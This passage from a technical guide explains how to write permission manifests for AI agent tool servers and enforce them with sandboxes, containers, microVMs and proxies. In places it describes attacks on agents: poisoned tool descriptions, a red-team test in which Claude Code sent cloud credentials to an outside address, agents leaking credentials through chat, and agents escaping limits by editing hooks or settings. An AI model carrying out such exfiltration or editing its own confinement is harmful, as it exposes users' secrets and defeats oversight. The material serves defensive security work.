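First, they posted the manifests for the top 96 servers as public requests and asked the maintainers to check them. About three quarters of the maintainers never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The headline figure of 80.9% accuracy is the 17 acceptances out of the 21 requests that had reached a verdict. With so few verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 92%, even if the maintainers who replied were typical.

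No maintainer reported a missing capability, which the researchers count as perfect recall. But a busy maintainer could easily overlook an omission, and the second test found many omissions.

In that test, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, 24 each, at about 20 minutes per server. The comparison covered 17 kinds of access, or 816 yes-or-no decisions in total. The generated manifests matched the handwritten ones on 787 of these, or 96.4%, but most of the decisions are easy. Judging by the survey, a typical server needs only about three of the 17 kinds of access, so a blank manifest would match roughly 80% of the time.

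Counting whole manifests gives a better idea of how much checking remains, because one wrong entry can break a tool. Of the 48 manifests, 28 (58%) matched the handwritten versions exactly. Fourteen differed in one entry, and the worst, for a server called Clerk, lacked four. Of the 29 mismatched entries, 23 were omissions and six were extras. The reported precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 don't fit these totals, since more omissions than extras should make recall lower than precision. The handwritten versions may also contain mistakes, because only one person wrote each.

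Someone still has to review these drafts and should mainly look for missing permissions. Enforcing the drafts without review would probably break more tools than it would leave with too many permissions.

### Reading the code

If a tool has no reliable manifest, an engineer can find out what it needs by reading its code, observing it as it runs or asking its developer. Each method is prone to different errors.

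The best place to start is the tool's code, because it reveals functions that nobody has used yet. However, an automated scanner has to understand the language the tool is written in. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested mcp-sec-audit, a program that searches for telltale patterns such as a call that starts another program. It found risky capabilities in both Python servers they tried but in none of the seven JavaScript servers, because its code scanner doesn't support JavaScript. A manifest based on that scan would have granted the JavaScript servers no permissions.

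A reader can also infer permissions that a tool doesn't need. One maintainer told Bühler and colleagues that a generated manifest included permission to read files for a server that only called web services. The same could happen to our email server if its mail library included an unused option to send mail by running a program on the user's machine. A scanner would detect that option and add permission to run commands.

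*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-FSD, a program for deciding which files a tool should reach. A language model drafts limits based on the folder where the server starts, the inputs that contain paths, and the tool's description. The program then adds any files the code visibly needs and tests whether a normal call still works.

For `git_add`, a tool that stages files for a commit, this gives read and write access to the project folder and read-only access to the software the tool depends on. The need for write access is easy to overlook, but Git has to update its own records in that folder when it stages a file. A successful call shows only that the limits aren't too tight for that call. They may still be too loose, and the researchers did not measure how often the inferred limits were right.

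### Observing the tool

Observing a tool as it runs works whatever programming language the tool is written in. The other half of mcp-sec-audit runs a server in a container, sends it test inputs and records which files, connections and commands it uses. It records these using eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. This half detected capabilities in all nine servers.

All nine servers in that test were deliberately vulnerable, so it didn't show what the program would report for a harmless one. Five of them received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The program may have been measuring something the five had in common, such as how they start up.

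The test inputs are also attacks, including attempts to make the server run commands. The recording shows what an attacker could make the server do, but a manifest that granted everything in it would permit the attacks. It is better to base the manifest on a recording of ordinary use.

Observing a tool in ordinary use can miss functions that are rarely used. Suppose 2% of calls to the email tool include an attachment. The chance that none of 50 observed calls includes one is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In that case, a manifest based on those calls would refuse file access, and the first person to attach a file would get an error.

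Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) found this gap on a larger scale in *Beyond Maliciousness*, a study of 6,309 agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads. About half contained evidence that they could run shell commands, but only about one in twelve did so when an agent tried them in a sandbox.

Their recordings also included activity that came from the agent rather than the skill. For a smaller group of skills, the researchers also ran the agent without the skill, and it still used the shell and read environment variables every time. An engineer who recorded only the runs with the skill could have granted the skill access that only the agent needed.

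### Asking the developer

Developers know what their tools are for, but many don't answer when asked, as the 96 requests showed. Those who do answer are often wrong. Skills have an optional field where authors can list the tools a skill may use. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, only 770 listed anything. Only 22% of those lists matched the skill, while 59% left out something the skill could do and 39% included something it had no apparent use for (some did both).

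Metano Labs, where several of the authors work, built the scanner that produced these figures, and no outsider has checked its labels. But a plausible explanation for developers listing too little is that the field doesn't restrict a skill. It only removes confirmation prompts for the tools it lists, so leaving one out doesn't break anything. Phone apps and browser extensions have enforced permissions, and studies found that their developers requested more than they needed. Tool developers will probably do the same once sandboxes enforce their manifests, because leaving something out will then break the tool.

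### Combining the three

People can agree on what a tool needs if they work carefully. In *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two authors separately wrote permission lists for 50 skills after reading the instructions and, where it helped, running the skill. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

A sensible routine is to have a model draft the manifest from the code, remove every entry that no function needs, and then run each function under the remaining limits. If the sandbox blocks an action, the engineer adds the permission only after finding out which function needs it.

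That last condition matters because code and recordings show what a tool does, which may be more than its job requires. *SkillScope* (2026) reports confirmed over-privilege in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. If a malicious email server reads the user's SSH key, that access appears in both its code and its recording, so a purely automatic method could list the key as something the server needs. Starting from the list of functions prevents this, because sending an email doesn't require reading an SSH key.

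### A manifest for the email tool

The manifest below uses AgentBound's names. For brevity, it lists each named resource next to its kind of access, although in AgentBound the user would choose the folder when the server runs.

```
{
  "description": "Sends email through one provider's web service.",
  "capabilities": {
    "mcp.ac.network.client":  ["api.mail.example:443"],
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read": ["MAIL_API_KEY", "MAIL_FROM"],
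    "mcp.ac.filesystem.read": ["/home/ana/outbox"]
  }
}
```

The sandbox provides the server's own code and libraries as read-only files, so the manifest doesn't list them. The manifest leaves out the other 15 kinds of access, so they are refused.

| Access | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing network | Only the provider's host, port 443 | The server can't send mail without it, and it never calls another service. |
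| Read environment variables | `MAIL_API_KEY` | The provider requires the key. Other variables may hold keys for other services. |
| | `MAIL_FROM` | The user sets the sender's address here, so the model doesn't have to choose it. |
| Read files | Only the `outbox` folder | Attachments need it. The user copies a file there before sending it. |
| Write files | Refused | The server doesn't save drafts, and the host can collect its log messages. |
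| Delete files | Refused | The user can clear the folder. |
| Set environment variables | Refused | The user chooses the settings before the server starts. |
| Run commands | Refused | The server uses a web service, so it doesn't need a mail program on this machine. |
| List or stop processes | Refused | Sending mail doesn't involve other programs. |
| Incoming network | Refused | The host talks to the server over standard input and output. |
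| Bluetooth | Refused | The server connects only over the internet. |
| Camera, microphone, screen capture | Refused | The server attaches existing files and doesn't record anything. |
| Speaker, notifications | Refused | The host tells the user whether the message was sent. |
| Location | Refused | A message doesn't need it. |
| Read the clipboard | Refused | The text arrives in the tool call, and people often copy passwords. |
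| Write to the clipboard | Refused | The server returns its result to the host. |

An attacker who takes over this server can read the messages that pass through it, the files in `outbox` and the key, but cannot access the SSH keys, the browser's cookies or the rest of the home directory.

The attacker can still send mail to anyone, because the manifest can specify a host but not a recipient. The host application could check the recipient before each call, which would help if someone had misled the model, but a compromised server can bypass this check by contacting the provider directly. As with the code-hosting token described earlier, only the provider can limit what the key allows, including whether it can read the inbox.

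Sending mail through a web service also makes it possible to restrict the tool's network access with ToolHive. Many email tools instead use SMTP, an older protocol. ToolHive's filtering proxy forwards only web traffic, and Stacklok's *network isolation* tells users to turn isolation off for a server that needs another protocol. An SMTP version of this tool would therefore have unrestricted outgoing access under ToolHive.

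### How fine a grant should be

If the manifest had granted "read environment variables" without naming any, the tool would still have worked, but every other key in the server's environment would have been exposed to it. One maintainer raised this objection with Bühler and colleagues, who agreed that the permission should name the exact variables.

Broad network permissions are just as easy to overlook. In an example in Stacklok's *custom permissions*, a server may connect to any address that ends in google.com. This includes services where anyone could open an account to receive stolen files, though the rule appears to cover only one company. Stacklok advises users to check such defaults and replace them if necessary.

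Finer grants take more work to maintain. If the email provider moves its service to a new address, a tool whose manifest lists the exact old host stops working, though a wildcard might have covered the new one. If the manifest named individual attachments instead of a folder, the user would have to edit it before almost every message and would soon be tempted to grant the whole home directory.

It makes sense for a grant to list things that rarely change, such as hosts and variables, by exact name, and to cover files that change daily by allowing access to a small folder. A grant is also worth splitting when one part of it is much more valuable to an attacker than the rest. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions*, for its coding agent Codex, lets the agent write to the project folder but denies it access to every file ending in `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. Those files are in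 the same folder as the code, so a grant for the folder alone would include them.

Permission to run commands is the hardest to narrow, because a shell can do most of what the other permissions control. SkillGuard has a second model inspect each command, and any script it uses, to infer what access it needs, and blocks the command if the analysis fails. But Pan and colleagues concluded from the errors they found that some high-risk permissions need a list of exactly what is allowed. If a tool runs only one known program, an engineer can write that list by hand.

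### Optional functions

The email server can read the user's files only so that it can attach them to messages. A server normally runs as a single process, so its permissions have to cover every function it offers, and it keeps them even while it sends a message without an attachment. As a result, even a rarely used function increases the damage the server could do whenever it is running.

Some of the maintainers who replied to Bühler and colleagues suggested marking capabilities as required or optional. A user who never sends attachments could then deny access to the folder used for attachments and keep the other capabilities. Huang, Tang and colleagues propose that each tool, rather than each server, declare the files it needs. To enforce a different limit for each tool, the sandbox would have to run the tools in separate processes, because otherwise they share the server's access.

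SkillGuard's manifests can also mark an entry "confirm", so the user decides whether to allow the access when the tool needs it. If the user approves it for the whole session, the original limits still apply. For example, approving an attachment from `outbox` does not give the tool access to the rest of the home directory.

When an engineer denies a tool an optional function, the model may switch to a more powerful tool that has it. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of how often models choose tools with more privilege than a task needs, found that models respond to missing optional features in this way. For example, if the email tool can't attach files, the model may use a full mailbox tool that can also read and delete mail. An engineer who refuses attachments should therefore check which of the agent's other tools can attach files, and remove any that the job doesn't need.

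## Choosing how strongly to isolate a tool

Several kinds of sandbox could enforce the email server's manifest, which allows one host, two variables and one folder. They differ in what the server still shares with the user's machine, which matters if the server attacks the sandbox itself. The most important shared component is usually the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A program opens a file or a connection by making a request to the kernel, called a *system call*. A flaw in the kernel can therefore let a program bypass every limit the kernel enforces.

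### Why the tool can't enforce its own limits

The simplest approach would be a library inside the tool server that refuses to open files outside the permitted folder, which would catch accidental violations. But *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) argues that such a library can't be a security boundary, because it runs in the same process as the code it checks. That code can skip the check, replace it in memory or change its result.

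The component that enforces a tool's permissions has to run outside the tool's process, with privileges the tool lacks. Moving it to another process doesn't help if the tool can edit that process's settings and give itself more access.

Isolation also has to cover every route to the resources it protects. Son built a system that checks tool calls in the kernel, and listed 59 routes from an agent to the rest of the machine. Six of them reached real resources without passing the check. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in an agent called IronClaw, which isolates tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server.

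Claude Code has this gap too. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, its sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not its other tools. A developer who turns it on hasn't sandboxed any MCP servers. Each server needs its own sandbox, which the developer can add by changing the command that starts it:

```
npx @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime <command that starts the server>
```

### Process sandboxes

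A tool in a process sandbox runs as an ordinary process on the host, but the kernel blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow. macOS has a built-in framework for this called Seatbelt. On Linux, engineers combine several mechanisms. Bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the file system, Landlock limits which files and network ports it can use, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces rules that are known in advance, while a supervisor outside the tool's process makes decisions that depend on what the tool is doing, such as whether it may connect to a particular address. The trusted computing base is the host's kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that starts the supervisor.

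Sandlock needs no administrator rights and added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time on a workstation. Starting the same program in Docker took about 44 times as long as in Sandlock. The Redis database ran as fast in Sandlock as without it, while Docker reached about 76% of that speed. Sending network messages through the supervisor increases the time for a short round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds, but a call to a language model takes thousands of times longer than that.

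A sandbox that starts this quickly can enclose a single tool call. Wang and Zheng suggest that a long-running server start each call as a child process with its own policy. The email server could then allow access to the `outbox` folder only for messages with attachments, instead of keeping that access all day.

Python, Node.js and common build tools ran unmodified in Sandlock once they had access to their temporary folders. Programs that control other software are harder to sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker and the file-watching program watchman as incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox. In WSL2, which runs Linux on Windows, sandboxed commands can't start Windows programs.

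Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, because the tool shares the host's kernel. They recommend a small virtual machine when potentially hostile customers share a computer.

### Containers

A container also uses the host's kernel, but it gives the tool a separate file system, process list and network. Its settings determine how well it isolates the tool. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends removing the container's administrative powers, making its main file system read-only, running it as an ordinary user and cutting off its direct network access.

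AgentBound runs each MCP server in a Docker container. Its trusted computing base includes Docker, the kernel features that separate containers, and the Python and Node.js software that the servers run on. Bühler and colleagues timed five servers with and without the container, leaving out the time to download and install packages:

| Server | Added start-up time, macOS | Added start-up time, Debian |
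|---|---|---|
| SSH key test server | 203 ms | 433 ms |
| Google Maps | 158 ms | 319 ms |
| Weather | 89 ms | 236 ms |
| Time | 160 ms | 181 ms |
| WeChat | 321 ms | 276 ms |

Each figure is the difference between two averages of five runs, so small differences between servers mean little. Once a server was running, the container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on macOS and 0.29 on Debian. The operations were reading a file, writing one, reading an environment variable and fetching a web page.

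Few users would notice these delays in a server that starts once per session. Even the server that started 162 times in a week in Corelight's lab would add only about 70 seconds of waiting that week with the longest of these delays. Starting a new container for every command adds much more. If an agent runs 30 commands a minute and Docker takes a quarter of a second to start each container, the agent spends about 8 seconds of every minute waiting. With Sandlock, it would wait less than a fifth of a second per minute.

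Containers also take work to set up, because a tool can't find files missing from the container's file system. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes test software that has to translate the locations of programs, settings and working folders before MCP servers work in containers.

On a Mac, containers have an extra layer of isolation. Prasakis (2026) notes in *SideKernel* that Docker Desktop and similar programs run Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a tool in one of them doesn't share the Mac's kernel. The tool can still change any of the user's folders that the container can write to.

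### gVisor

gVisor, developed by Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the tool's system calls itself. An attacker would have to break gVisor first, and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. Both remain in the trusted computing base. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) therefore ranks gVisor below full virtualization. It also notes that gVisor lacks some system calls, so it runs fewer programs than Docker does.

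How much gVisor slows a tool depends on what the tool does. Anthropic estimates that pure computation takes almost no extra time, simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files runs up to 10 to 200 times slower. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in healthcare, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection and 20 to 40% more time for reading files sequentially. The agents' models took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so users were unlikely to notice the added delay. gVisor therefore suits a tool that calls a web service, but it could make a tool that indexes a large source tree too slow to use.

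### Virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. The trusted computing base includes the *hypervisor*, which runs the machine, and the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda service, runs *microVMs*, virtual machines with very few of these devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent platform that chose Firecracker because it offered the strongest isolation of the options that started fast enough to give every job its own machine.

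How fast that is depends on what the clock covers. Anthropic gives a boot time of under 125 milliseconds for Firecracker. *Nanvix* (2026) measured the time from a request to the first reply, including network set-up, and got a much higher figure:

| Isolation | Median time to first reply | Median round trip once running |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3 ms | 0.12 ms |
| Firecracker, restored from a snapshot | 69 ms | not reported separately |
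| gVisor | 161 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, started from scratch | 1,055 ms | 0.24 ms |

A snapshot is a saved copy of a machine that has already booted. *Aquifer* (2026) calls restoring one the main remedy for slow microVM starts. In the *Nanvix* test, Firecracker responded faster than gVisor once both were running, so gVisor does not always have lower overhead on a server that runs all day.

Memory is often the larger overhead. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains its agents. One of the platform's computers has run up to 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs at once. MicroVMs use more memory partly because each keeps its own copies of files that the host has already loaded. Sharing those copies cut peak memory use by 40% in a test. Renting the host from a cloud provider can add more overhead, because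 the host is often a virtual machine itself. *ParaCell* (2026) cites earlier work in which this nesting increased the start-up time of containers in virtual machines by 114%.

MicroVMs run ordinary Linux software, including Docker, so they suit tools that a process sandbox would break. Full virtual machines suit tools that need another operating system, such as Android, or a graphical desktop, but they emulate more devices than microVMs, which gives an attacker more code to attack. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine isn't enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills.

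### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a compact program format that runs inside another program, called a runtime. A WebAssembly module can't open files, make connections or issue system calls itself, as *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) explains, and can call only the functions its host supplies. WASI, the standard interface for these functions, uses capabilities, similar to the tickets in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. The host can give a module access to one folder without giving it any way to refer to others.

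The trusted computing base for WebAssembly is the runtime, the functions the host supplies, and the kernel beneath them. WebAssembly modules run nearly as fast as ordinary programs, but their start-up times vary. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) compared a WebAssembly runtime with Firecracker and found that Firecracker's start-up times varied less between simple and complex functions. An engineer who chooses WebAssembly for quick starts should measure how long the actual tool takes to start.

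Compatibility is the main obstacle to running tools in WebAssembly. Bühler and colleagues cite a figure that 93.3% of MCP servers are written in JavaScript or Python. These servers would need to be rewritten or bundled with an interpreter. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a scanner that runs tools under WASI where it can, with selected environment variables, one folder and no network access by default. The scanner starts other servers as ordinary programs, and the paper recommends adding Docker or bubblewrap for untrusted ones. WebAssembly therefore works best for small tools written for it from the start, such as a unit converter.

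### Anthropic's three patterns

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it isolates three of its products. It argued that the strength of the isolation should depend on how well the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

A tool can run in a temporary container on a server. In the claude.ai chat service, for example, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's computers, and the files last only for the session. The user has nothing to approve, and the code can't reach the user's machine. The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers separate from each other. The drawback is that the agent can't work directly on files on the user's computer.

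*A process sandbox on the user's machine.* Claude Code has to work with a developer's own files and programs. It first asked for permission before every write, shell command or network connection, but users soon paid less attention to the prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox, based on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, that allows writes only in the project folder and blocks the network by default. Prompts fell by 84%. A command that fails inside the sandbox can run outside it if the user agrees. Anthropic considers this acceptable for developers, who can usually read a shell command and judge its risk. Administrators can turn this exception off.

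Anthropic used a virtual machine on the user's computer to isolate Claude Cowork. The product is for office workers, many of whom can't judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. The virtual machine could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant the agent an exception.

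Under that design, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still confines the code Claude writes. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the agent now reads and writes files and fetches web pages directly on the user's device, under a permission system in the application. These actions are therefore restricted by Anthropic's own code rather than the hypervisor, and Anthropic warns that custom code tends to be the weakest layer.

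Cowork has since moved closer to the first pattern. New sessions run in the cloud by default, and only existing desktop installations still use the local virtual machine.

### Why Anthropic moved local tool servers out

Anthropic said it moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine partly because they needed to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer. It also said that the servers were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and that updates to the virtual machine could break the packages they depended on.

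A compromised server running outside the virtual machine can use most of the user's access, even though the code Claude writes is still confined. Moving Cowork to the cloud doesn't change this for servers that stay on the user's device. Administrators can turn local servers off, which leaves cloud sessions with only file tools limited to folders the user has connected.

These are good reasons not to put every server into one shared virtual machine, but weaker reasons to run servers with no sandbox. A separate container for each server, with its own pinned packages, would keep an update to one from breaking another. A server that needs a local database could run in a process sandbox that allows a connection to that database and blocks access to the SSH keys. Each sandbox would need its own configuration, which is a lot to ask of an office worker, but an administrator could write it once for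 each approved server.

Some tools don't fit well within any isolation boundary. A server that controls desktop applications or starts other programs needs much of the user's own access, so its safety depends mostly on careful vetting.

### What security software can no longer see

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity. It can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appears to it as a single process, so it misses a stolen file or a strange command there. It can't monitor cloud sessions either, because they don't run on those computers.

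Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but it acknowledged in May that reading logs afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. If a company routes all the tool's traffic through a proxy on the host, the proxy can record every connection, but not what the tool did with files inside the virtual machine. Process sandboxes are easier to monitor because the tool remains an ordinary process on the host, where EDR software can observe it.

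### Flaws in the boundary itself

Every boundary can have flaws, and the remedy depends on where they are. If they are in a shared kernel, the operator can install updates promptly or give the tool a separate kernel. Hypervisors also need updates, and removing devices the tool doesn't use leaves less code that could contain a flaw.

Configuration mistakes can undo a strong boundary even when the software has no flaws. Shen and colleagues advise engineers never to give an MCP server's container access to Docker's control socket, because anyone with that access can control the host. They also recommend several layers of isolation. DeepSeek does this by running its containers inside virtual machines, so an attacker who escapes a container still hasn't reached the physical computer.

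Custom components, such as the proxy that failed at Anthropic, deserve the most suspicion.

### Matching the boundary to the tool

The six kinds of boundary don't form a simple ranking. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less strongly than microVMs, but argues that Seatbelt is hard to place because its strength depends on the attack. Permissions often matter more than the boundary. An email server that can read the whole home directory from inside a microVM is more dangerous than one that can read only `outbox` from inside a process sandbox, unless the attacker can break the kernel.

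A boundary also has to be convenient enough for people to use. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample came largely from Prasakis's own contacts, so the true share could be quite different. Respondents cited obstacles such as difficult installation and trouble sharing files with the sandbox. Most people who have no sandbox would gain more from a process sandbox they leave switched on than from a microVM they soon abandon.

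The table assumes that the engineer has already written narrow permissions for the tool.

| Tool | Boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small converter or calculator written for WebAssembly | WebAssembly with no grants | It needs no files or network access. |
| Local server that calls one web service, such as the email server | Container or process sandbox | It needs little from the host, and the start-up delay occurs once per session. |
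| Short commands that an agent runs many times a minute | Process sandbox | Starting a container each time would add noticeable delays. |
| Server that needs a local database | Process sandbox that allows only that connection | It can reach the database without the rest of the user's files. |
| Code from a model or a stranger, on a user's machine | MicroVM | A flaw in the guest's kernel doesn't directly expose the host. |
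| The same code on a server shared by several customers | MicroVM, or gVisor if the code opens few files | Customers need protection from one another as well. |
| Tool that builds or runs containers | MicroVM with Docker inside | The tool gets its own Docker and no control over the host's. |
| Tool that needs Android or a graphical desktop | Full virtual machine without unnecessary devices | Smaller boundaries can't run the software. |
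| Tool that controls the user's own desktop applications | No strong boundary; vet it carefully or refuse it | Its job requires the access a sandbox would remove. |
| Vendor's remote server | None on the user's machine; use a narrow token | The vendor controls the computer it runs on. |

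## Enforcing limits on files and network access

Any boundary an engineer chooses for the email server must restrict the server's file access to the `outbox` folder and its network access to the provider's host. Different mechanisms enforce these two limits, but each limit depends on the other.

### Why one limit isn't enough

Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious tool server that tries to steal the user's private SSH key, and ran it in three ways. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With network access off, it read the key but couldn't send it. In the full sandbox, it couldn't open the key file.

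Turning off the network was enough in that test, but a server can also leak data through its replies to the model. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes tests in which network limits kept the company's security team from taking credentials directly, so the team persuaded the agents to reveal them in the chat. The limits still helped, because working through the agent was slower and less reliable, but blocking a tool from reading a key prevents it from leaking that key by any route.

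Unrestricted file access also undermines a network limit. A tool that can write anywhere can edit the settings that confine it, or add a command to a start-up file so that another program runs the command with full network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access.

Either limit can also stop a theft that the model itself carries out. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the cloud credentials on the machine and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so defences that scan for suspicious text had nothing to detect. A sandbox that either hid the credentials file or blocked the address would have prevented the theft.

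### Mounting folders

A tool in a container or virtual machine starts with a file system that contains none of the user's files. The engineer *mounts* a folder to make it appear there, and chooses what the tool may do with it. Claude Cowork has three modes:

| Mode | What the tool can do | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files | Attachments in `outbox` |
| Read-write | Read, create, change and delete files | A folder for temporary results |
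| Read-write, no delete | Read, create and change files | A shared folder of reports that the tool updates |

The no-delete mode does not stop a tool from erasing a file's contents, because the emptied file still exists. Bühler and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a poisoned tool description tells the model to overwrite each file with empty content as soon as it has read it. A read-only mount stops this attack, but a folder that a tool can write to needs a backup the tool can't reach.

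Process sandboxes usually work with lists of paths. By default, Claude Code's sandbox limits where shell commands can write but lets them read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic gives these settings for blocking the home directory while keeping the current project readable:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."] }
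  }
}
```

The dot means the project folder only if these lines are in the project's settings file. In the user's personal settings, it means Claude Code's settings folder, so the project stays unreadable.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* requires blocking writes outside the working folder but only recommends blocking reads. That makes some sense for a coding agent, which may need the developer's usual settings and programs. A server that reads attachments from one folder has no such need, so blocking its other reads has almost no downside.

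### Checking a path

Suppose a file server may read only `/home/ana/outbox`, and the model requests `/home/ana/outbox/report.pdf`. The path looks safe. But `report.pdf` could be a *symbolic link*, a file that redirects to another path, and it could lead to Ana's SSH key. Anthropic warns that a sandbox has to resolve such links before it checks the path. The correct order is:

1. Follow every link in the requested path to find the file's real location.
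2. Find the real location of the permitted folder in the same way.
3. Refuse the request unless the file is inside the folder.
4. Open the same file that passed the check.

Step 4 matters because another program could replace the file with a link just after the check. A mount avoids most of these problems. Inside a container, a link to the SSH key leads to a path in the container's own file system, where there is no key.

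Rules that protect a path need the same care. For example, `.git` is normally a folder, but it can also be a file that points to a Git folder elsewhere. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex makes both the file and the folder it points to read-only.

### Keeping the grants out of the tool's reach

A coding agent's settings are often stored in the project folder, which the agent needs to edit. Those settings may include the sandbox's own rules, commands that start MCP servers, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. NVIDIA notes that hooks and server start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can escape its limits without attacking the kernel.

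Codex and Claude Code both protect some files inside writable folders. Codex keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its settings, hooks and list of MCP servers, and to shell start-up files in the project. On Linux, it also puts empty read-only files in place of missing settings files while a command runs, so that the command can't create them and write its own rules.

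Users can't exempt one of these paths from Claude Code's protection, which occasionally breaks ordinary work, such as a Git merge that has to replace a protected file. NVIDIA also recommends that users edit such files directly and that the agent be unable to change them, even with the user's approval. Someone approving a long series of edits could easily miss the one that removes the sandbox.

The email server's manifest and the list of resources Ana has approved also belong in a folder that the server can't write to. The sandbox should read them before the server starts.

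Trusted software on the host may later act on files that a tool wrote inside its sandbox, so engineers should treat those files as untrusted input. They should also never let a tool write to a place where another program looks for code to load or run.

### Firewall rules based on addresses

The list of outside destinations a sandboxed program may contact is its *egress allowlist*. People write the list as names, such as `api.mail.example`, but a basic firewall works with numeric IP addresses. AgentBound, the system that enforces manifests in containers, converts one into the other each time it starts a server:

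1. A script in the container installs the server's package from npm or PyPI while the network is still open.
2. The script looks up the IP addresses of each allowed host.
3. It adds a firewall rule that permits connections to each address.
4. It blocks all other traffic.

Bühler and colleagues chose this method because filtering by name would have required software too heavy to justify for a sandbox on one computer. In their tests, the method stopped malicious map and weather servers from connecting to addresses that the manifests didn't allow.

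The rules can go out of date because large services often change their addresses. If the email provider's address changes after step 2, the server stops working until someone updates the rules, and the old address may later belong to someone else. *Caging the Agents* reports that its allowlists needed either periodic updates or software that tracks domain names. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to running agents on the Kubernetes container platform, describes address-based rules as insufficient and requires a firewall that can filter by domain name.

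Many unrelated websites can also share an address, so a rule that permits one permits the rest. Even if every site had its own address, the firewall would have very little information about each connection. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to some address on port 443.

A more serious weakness is that AgentBound installs the package before blocking the network. TanStack's malware ran during installation. Docker attaches folders and environment variables when it creates a container, so a malicious installer could probably read everything Ana had granted and send it anywhere. It would be safer to install the package in a separate container with no user files or keys, save the result, and start the server from that copy with the network already restricted.

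OpenAI's cloud version of Codex installs dependencies with network access, then runs the agent offline by default. It makes the user's secrets available during installation and removes them before the agent starts, which protects them from a misled agent but not from a malicious dependency.

A sandbox that switches from a setup policy to a stricter one has to complete the switch before any untrusted work begins. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes sandboxes that do this before the agent's first command. The command that makes the switch doesn't finish until the stricter policy is in force, so the agent never runs under the setup policy.

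### Filtering through a proxy

A *proxy* is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. If Ana runs the email server in Anthropic's sandbox, a request to send a message takes this route:

1. The server has no direct route to the internet. It can connect only to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
2. The server's web library reads the proxy's location from an environment variable and requests a connection to `api.mail.example` on port 443.
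3. The proxy looks for that host and port on the allowlist. If they aren't there, the connection fails.
4. The proxy looks up the host's current address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as those of Ana's own machine.
5. The proxy connects to the provider and passes encrypted data in both directions.

The proxy looks up the address for each connection, so the rules keep working when the provider changes addresses. Step 4 stops an attacker who controls an allowed name from pointing it at a private service on Ana's machine. Codex has a similar check that also covers private networks. OpenAI warns that an address can still change between the check and the connection.

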